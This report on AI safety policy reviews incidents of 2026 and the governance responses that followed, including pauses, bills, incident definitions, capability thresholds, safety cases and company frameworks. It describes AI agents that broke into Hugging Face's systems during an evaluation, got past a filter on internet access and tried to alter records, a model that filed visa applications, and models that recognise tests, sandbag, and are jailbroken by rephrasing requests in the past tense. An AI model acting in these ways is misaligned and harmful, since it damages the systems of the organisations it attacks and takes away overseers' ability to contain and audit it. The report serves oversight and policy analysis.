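OpenAI and Anthropic acted on their own during August. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering training and tool use by its most capable models, after an agent in training got past a filter on internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards.

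Senator Edward Markey proposed a body closer to the NTSB. According to ExecutiveGov, his bill would create an independent five-member board with no regulatory powers. The board could subpoena evidence, would have to publish its findings, and would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. Because it would deal with cybersecurity, it would be better suited to a case like Hugging Face than to a false tip to the police.

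Congress passed neither bill before the November midterm elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that no AI safety bill had enough support to advance. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, and President Trump called the alarm over AI a "hoax". Two weeks later Trump signed an accord with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The accord relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

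| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | House kill switch bill | None unless Congress passes it |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pauses | Voluntary |
| August | Alabama attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI | Binding |
| By early September | California attorney general's investigation | Existing legal powers |
| September | Markey's investigation board bill | None unless Congress passes it |
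| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission confirms a probe of AI companies | Existing legal powers |
| October | Super Intelligence Force tells developers to disclose incidents | No new statute |
| October | Federal practices for control incidents | Voluntary |

The binding responses all rely on powers that officials had before July. The Federal Trade Commission's probe may not count as a response, since Axios reported in September that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

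### Defining a control incident

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, in early October. After Anthropic's disclosures that month, the task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. It then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for doing so. A day later, according to Hoefer, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents that occur while companies train and test advanced agents.

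The agencies define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The definition doesn't require harm to outsiders. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident, so an event can be both, as the Hugging Face incident was. The visa applications look like only a control incident, since nobody hacked anything. The agencies don't count cases where an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving as control incidents.

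A control near-miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. By these definitions, the agents' movement through OpenAI's network in June would probably already have counted as an incident, or at least a near-miss. Even the July attack did not count as an incident under California's binding law.

The practices also ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that agents cannot easily alter, find root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. Agreeing on terms is an advance, since *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The agencies could move fast partly because they had begun before the breach, so in Kingdon's terms the policy stream had something ready when the problem arose. Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident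 Management* (2026) was already outlining the problem for NIST in May.

### Congress after the midterms

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Data centres also raise local concerns, so the poll cannot show how many of these voters were thinking about AI incidents.

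House members from both parties then formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of incidents quickly and inform Congress's response. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the most developed of the safety bills, to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the bill, has not agreed to the changes. Democrats also plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

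In early December, AP found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. The leading proposals included mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluation and a kill switch, and lawmakers still disagreed about whether federal rules should override state ones. The Senate majority is four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and the majorities in both chambers are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so any law will need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature.

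### Was it a warning shot?

Some advocates of halting work on superintelligence have proposed conditions that a warning shot must meet to lead to effective action. It has to come early enough for people to respond, and be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must also attribute it to AI and react by opposing further AI development instead of wanting more of it.

The Hugging Face breach does best on attribution, because OpenAI admitted responsibility and the agents' messages showed what they had done. It was probably also timely, because OpenAI could still stop its agents once it knew what they were doing. It was sudden enough, since the public learned of the attack and its cause within a week, though further disclosures over the next three months may have seemed less remarkable as they accumulated.

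The breach was much less visceral. It affected servers and private code repositories, and most people had no reason to notice. Whether it was unexpected depends on the audience. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, but in 2024 eight members of Congress had called the dangers behind SB 1047 "hypothetical". The breach gave those members the most reason to change their minds. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill, though Khanna called for a federal institute to regulate the kind of training involved.

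There was some backlash. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and 64% of Americans said in a September AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast, though one poll cannot show how much the breach changed opinion. Most of the official response focused on monitoring and containing AI systems. A few proposals went further, including Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence permanently, but none became law.

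### Did institutions learn?

Optimists can point to the speed of the response. After the Colgan crash, the NTSB took nearly a year to agree on a probable cause. In this case, investigators published a detailed explanation in six weeks, and federal agencies had written definitions and practices within three months, even though nobody had died. METR called OpenAI's release of raw transcripts an "excellent precedent" for independent investigation.

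The case against this view is that reactive competence also requires preventing the harm from recurring. OpenAI had strengthened containment and widened its monitoring by 18 August, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. But on 20 September another of its agents got past a restriction on internet access. OpenAI detected the breach, stopped the training run and published an account within about five days, so its detection seems to have improved more than its containment. Anthropic's model was still filing visa applications in August, weeks after the company disclosed its own breaches.

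Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in *Will there be warning shots?* that earlier signs of misbehaviour had met a "collective shrug", and predicted that each slightly more serious escape attempt would seem like old news. Congress, the White House and voters did react in 2026, but almost everything that followed was a promise, a practice or a bill, and companies kept building more capable models between pauses. OpenAI said that some ways of cheating could still slip through as its models and training tasks became more complex.

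The investigators also relied on the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI had kept. It let them reconstruct the July attack even though the agents had tried to alter other records. Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. If later models reveal less of their reasoning or get better at falsifying logs, investigators with the same access would learn less from the next attack.

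## Which AI safeguards are meant to work before a failure?

Incident reports and shutdown orders deal with AI failures that have already begun. Companies and governments have also built safeguards meant to take effect before a model harms anyone, and the people who run them have to make decisions with less evidence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews research for governments, with help from advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because AI systems improve month by month while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers may bring in rules that fail or do harm if they act early, but they may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

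This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but Collingridge expected a technology's effects to become clear over time. AI developers hold much of the evidence, including what went wrong during development and how a model performed in internal tests, and they often have commercial reasons not to publish it. A government may therefore learn little by waiting.

### How much evidence should a rule need?

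In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should hold risks to "a high evidentiary standard" before committing heavily to a policy. They also wanted research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing technology. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing California's SB 1047 that year, saying that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence.

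Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the existing evidence is a biased sample. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions that had caused it, so other developers could not learn from them. Researchers also study what they can measure easily, and many work for companies that regulation would affect. Five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had industry ties that it did not originally disclose.

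Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it does not refute the 2024 article, which also called for incident reporting, monitoring and testing.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the process rule will produce evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registering advanced models, assessing their risks and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the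 15 and the United Kingdom one.

By the summer of 2025, several people who wrote the 2024 article were urging governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect independent researchers who probe models for faults. They still disagree with Casper and colleagues about tone and urgency, but they now disagree much less about what to do first.

Casper and colleagues seem right about process rules, since delay helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. Documentation rules also correct a bad incentive. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the document in court. But a registered and well-documented model can still be dangerous, so at some point somebody has to decide whether to restrict it.

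### Capability thresholds

People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Many AI companies have adopted if-then commitments for this reason. A developer might promise to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use biological weapons. The developer sets this level of ability, called a capability threshold, in advance.

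At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage the risks of their most capable models. Bengio and colleagues compared the frameworks in force in 2025, and a selection from their comparison shows how much the developers' commitments differed.

| Developer | Trigger in 2025 | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Critical": could create unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Halt further development until safeguards meet a matching standard |
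| Meta | "Critical" risk | Stop development |
| Anthropic | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse | Apply stricter deployment or security standards, or both |
| Amazon | Potential for significant harm to the public | No public deployment without suitable safeguards |
| Microsoft | "High" or "critical" risk | Further review and safeguards |
| xAI | Scores on public tests of dangerous abilities | Heightened safeguards in high-risk situations |

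Developers typically test a new model for dangerous abilities, add safeguards if the results call for them, and then assess the remaining risk. In 2025 several announced either that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold or that it had set off an early warning, and they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. This was a modest use of anticipatory competence, because the companies acted while still uncertain instead of waiting for someone to be harmed.

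On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers but limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios. Reaching the Critical level therefore restricted who could use some of Astra's functions but did not prevent its release. OpenAI had set the threshold for that level, judged that Astra had crossed it, and then judged its own safeguards good enough to release the model.

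### Holding back a model

OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. This is the clearest recent example of a company giving up a product because of a test result. The decision was partly reactive, since it came after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

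A capability threshold would not obviously have led to this decision. OpenAI's 2025 framework set risk tiers for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was that it exceeded its instructions, which is more about behaviour than ability. OpenAI had to use its discretion, and another company with the same test results could have released the model without violating a similar framework.

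Withholding a model's release also protects only the public, and only from what customers would do with the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, so a later release date would not have prevented the attack.

A promise to pause development is a broad safeguard meant to work before a failure. Anthropic's policy used to include a pledge to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor and Transformer.

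There is a reasonable case for dropping the pledge. If a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will build the most capable models, and the careful company will have less influence over how the industry behaves. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic carry on. Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training in August, so dropping the pledge did not mean it would never stop, but outsiders can no longer point to a written promise.

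### Safety cases

Some AI companies' frameworks, including Google's, mention safety cases, the structured arguments that Britain required of offshore oil operators after Piper Alpha.

A developer can make three arguments that an AI model is safe. The first is that the model lacks the skills to cause serious harm. The second is that the developer's controls would prevent harm even if the model had those skills and tried to use them. The third is that the model is aligned and therefore unlikely to try.

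Each form of argument depends on different evidence. An inability argument relies on tests of the model's skills and no longer holds once the model passes them. A control argument relies on barriers and monitoring, so a developer has to show that a capable model could not get around them. OpenAI wrongly assumed this in July. An alignment argument depends on knowing what a model will do in untested situations, and researchers still can't reliably explain why models produce the outputs they do.

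In September 2026 OpenAI said safety cases should be required before major training runs. This would help with dangers that arise during training or internal use, which a review before release comes too late to prevent. It would also make the case harder to write, because the model could not yet be tested. A developer would have to predict its abilities from smaller models, or assume the worst, as the physicists did for atmospheric ignition, and show that the controls would still work.

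The operator of a British oil platform has to persuade the regulator that its safety argument is sound, but Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate an AI developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. If a company both writes and accepts its own safety argument, the exercise may still expose weak points, but it gives outsiders little assurance.

### Risk models borrowed from other industries

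A safety case starts from the conclusion that a system is safe and gathers support for it, while a risk model starts from what could go wrong. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that risk models should feed into safety cases. Most of them work at SaferAI, a group that assesses AI companies' risk management. They define risk modelling as scenario building, which sets out the steps from a source of danger to actual harm, combined with risk estimation, which works out how likely and how severe each path is.

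Suppose 50 groups a year try to shut down an electricity company. Each has to find a software flaw (10% likely), get in unnoticed (20%) and cause a blackout before the company responds (5%).

Expected blackouts a year = 50 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.05

The estimate is one blackout every 20 years. If a new AI model raises the chance of finding a flaw to 30%, the estimate becomes one every seven years. A model that can find flaws may also be good at avoiding detection, and if it raises the chance of avoiding detection to 40%, the estimate becomes about one every three years. Someone who treated the two steps as unrelated would miss this second increase.

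Developers mostly publish only capability test results, which would inform the first number in this example. Touzet and colleagues point out that such scores are an input to a risk model, not its result. The other numbers depend on how many people would attack, whom they would target and how well the targets can defend themselves, which no test of the AI model can measure.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine estimates of risk with deterministic requirements. Under a deterministic requirement, a system must be able to withstand a specified event, however unlikely. A reactor's designers, for example, must show that the core would stay cool if its largest pipe broke. Engineers can show this because they know what every part of a reactor does. AI developers don't have this knowledge of their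 models, which they produce by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs improve. The researchers therefore want more work on AI systems that can be proven safe.

They also suggest that regulators require developers to model risks, that independent experts audit the risk models, and that regulators compare the results with a risk limit fixed in advance. This division of labour is sensible, but AI lacks nuclear power's long operating records, so experts would have to guess many of the probabilities. A fixed limit would also give developers a reason to guess low.

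### What the law requires in advance

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer then has extra duties, and can show that it meets them by signing a code of practice. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, and the code also asks them to model risks. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the date given in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary by the British research group BISI on the review by Bengio and colleagues.

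The training-compute threshold is easy to apply but misses some capable models. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that developers can make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. An ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might then need only 10^24, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Developers can also fine-tune a smaller model or reuse parts of existing ones.

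Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on training compute for process rules, where a mistake means that a company does unnecessary paperwork. They are more doubtful about using them for bans. Such thresholds also let a regulator act before a dangerous model exists, because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts.

California relies on the companies' own promises. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates that framework. But lawyers do not yet know what would count as a violation, and a company that promises little is less likely to commit one. Illinois will add audits from 2028, a measure California's legislators had decided against.

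### How the companies' frameworks score

Laws now refer to these frameworks, so the commitments in them matter. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), also at SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion.

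Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the 12 on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
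| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low scores alone prove little, because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues also judged written commitments rather than what companies do, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment. Siméon Campos, who led the study that supplied the criteria, also took part in the assessment. The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is more informative, because at least one company had already put each commitment in the ceiling in writing. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy other industries without new science.

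Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already listed, a serious gap in documents meant to anticipate danger. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, and phrases such as "may consider" for steps as important as a pause.

Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why. Anthropic's top score was for a policy it replaced two months later, so the score may not reflect the company's current position.

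### When prevention fails

Frameworks include much less about what to do if the safeguards fail. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2026), Mengesha accepts that prevention should come first but argues that even very reliable safeguards will not stop everything. If they worked 99% of the time, there would still be a 63% chance of at least one failure in a hundred independent dangerous situations.

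A serious failure could involve the developer, cloud providers, power companies and several government agencies. Existing frameworks mostly deal with each kind of danger separately and within one company. Mengesha describes failures that these frameworks do not cover, such as a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems, or a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself further. In such cases, the people responsible would have to work out their roles during the crisis.

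The reason is partly economic. A company that prepares for emergencies pays the full cost, while everyone benefits, so each company has a reason to leave the work to others. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments modelled on climate negotiations, players who did not know the threshold for catastrophe contributed too little to prevent it, even when they all wanted to.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose a set of possible emergencies, and companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and run drills. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts or computing. Companies might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to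 act when the conditions set in their own plan arose.

Other fields already have parts of this system. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain outbreaks within set time limits, and the IAEA has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so officials do not have to agree on terms during an emergency. With even a simple registry, Hugging Face might have known whom to call in July. But the registry is only a proposal, and it would work best for emergencies that somebody had thought to include. A company might also file a plan that it could not carry out.

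### Tests that a model may recognise

Thresholds and inability arguments depend on tests, and those tests are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In some experiments, models have also underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

A clean test result can be much weaker evidence of safety if a model can recognise the test and hide what it can do. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and their test would detect the ability 90% of the time. After a clean result, they should lower their estimate to about 2%. If a dangerous model would recognise the test half the time and hide the ability whenever it did, they should lower it only to about 12%. If it would always recognise the test and hide the ability, the estimate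 should stay at 20%. The developers may not know which of these cases they are in.

Tests also miss dangers even when models aren't hiding them. Researchers got past some models' safeguards by rewriting harmful requests in the past tense. In another study, models trained to sound warmer made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals, including giving unsafe medical advice, but did about as well on standard tests.

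Triggers and safeguards are more reliable when they don't depend on a model's cooperation. A model cannot lower the amount of computing its developer used by behaving well, and a locked network port stays locked whether or not the model cooperates. However, the amount of computing is a crude measure of danger, and locking ports requires engineers to know every route the model could use to get out.

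### Companies that judge themselves

The person who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold usually works for the company that wants to sell it. The FAA's handling of the 737 MAX shows that even a regulator can set the bar for stopping too high, and a company under commercial pressure has more reason to do so. Other industries counter this with senior staff whose job is to challenge such decisions. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies and found a median score of 0% for having a dedicated risk executive. Only Anthropic described a similar post in detail. Seven of the 12 scored 0% on internal audit.

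Outside auditors could help if they have enough access. An audit as limited as METR and Redwood's investigation of the July attack would reveal little about whether a company had kept its promises.

### Competitors that may not stop

Competition may keep even a company that judges itself honestly from acting on its conclusion. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals, and that governments face a similar choice if they see AI as a contest between countries. Suppose five companies could each build a dangerous model and each had an independent 80% chance of stopping. The chance that all five would stop is only about 33%. In practice, the companies would influence one another. One pause might make the next easier to justify, or it might lead the others to speed up.

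Several frameworks measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. This is reasonable for a single decision, because withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. Over time, though, it can lower everyone's standards. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the riskiest one available, the accepted risk can nearly double after seven releases, even if every company follows its own rule.

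Casper and colleagues suggest that courts could raise standards by comparing a developer's documented precautions with those of its peers. A careless company would then have to explain why it did less than a careful one. None of the seven jurisdictions in their February 2025 review had given its courts this power.
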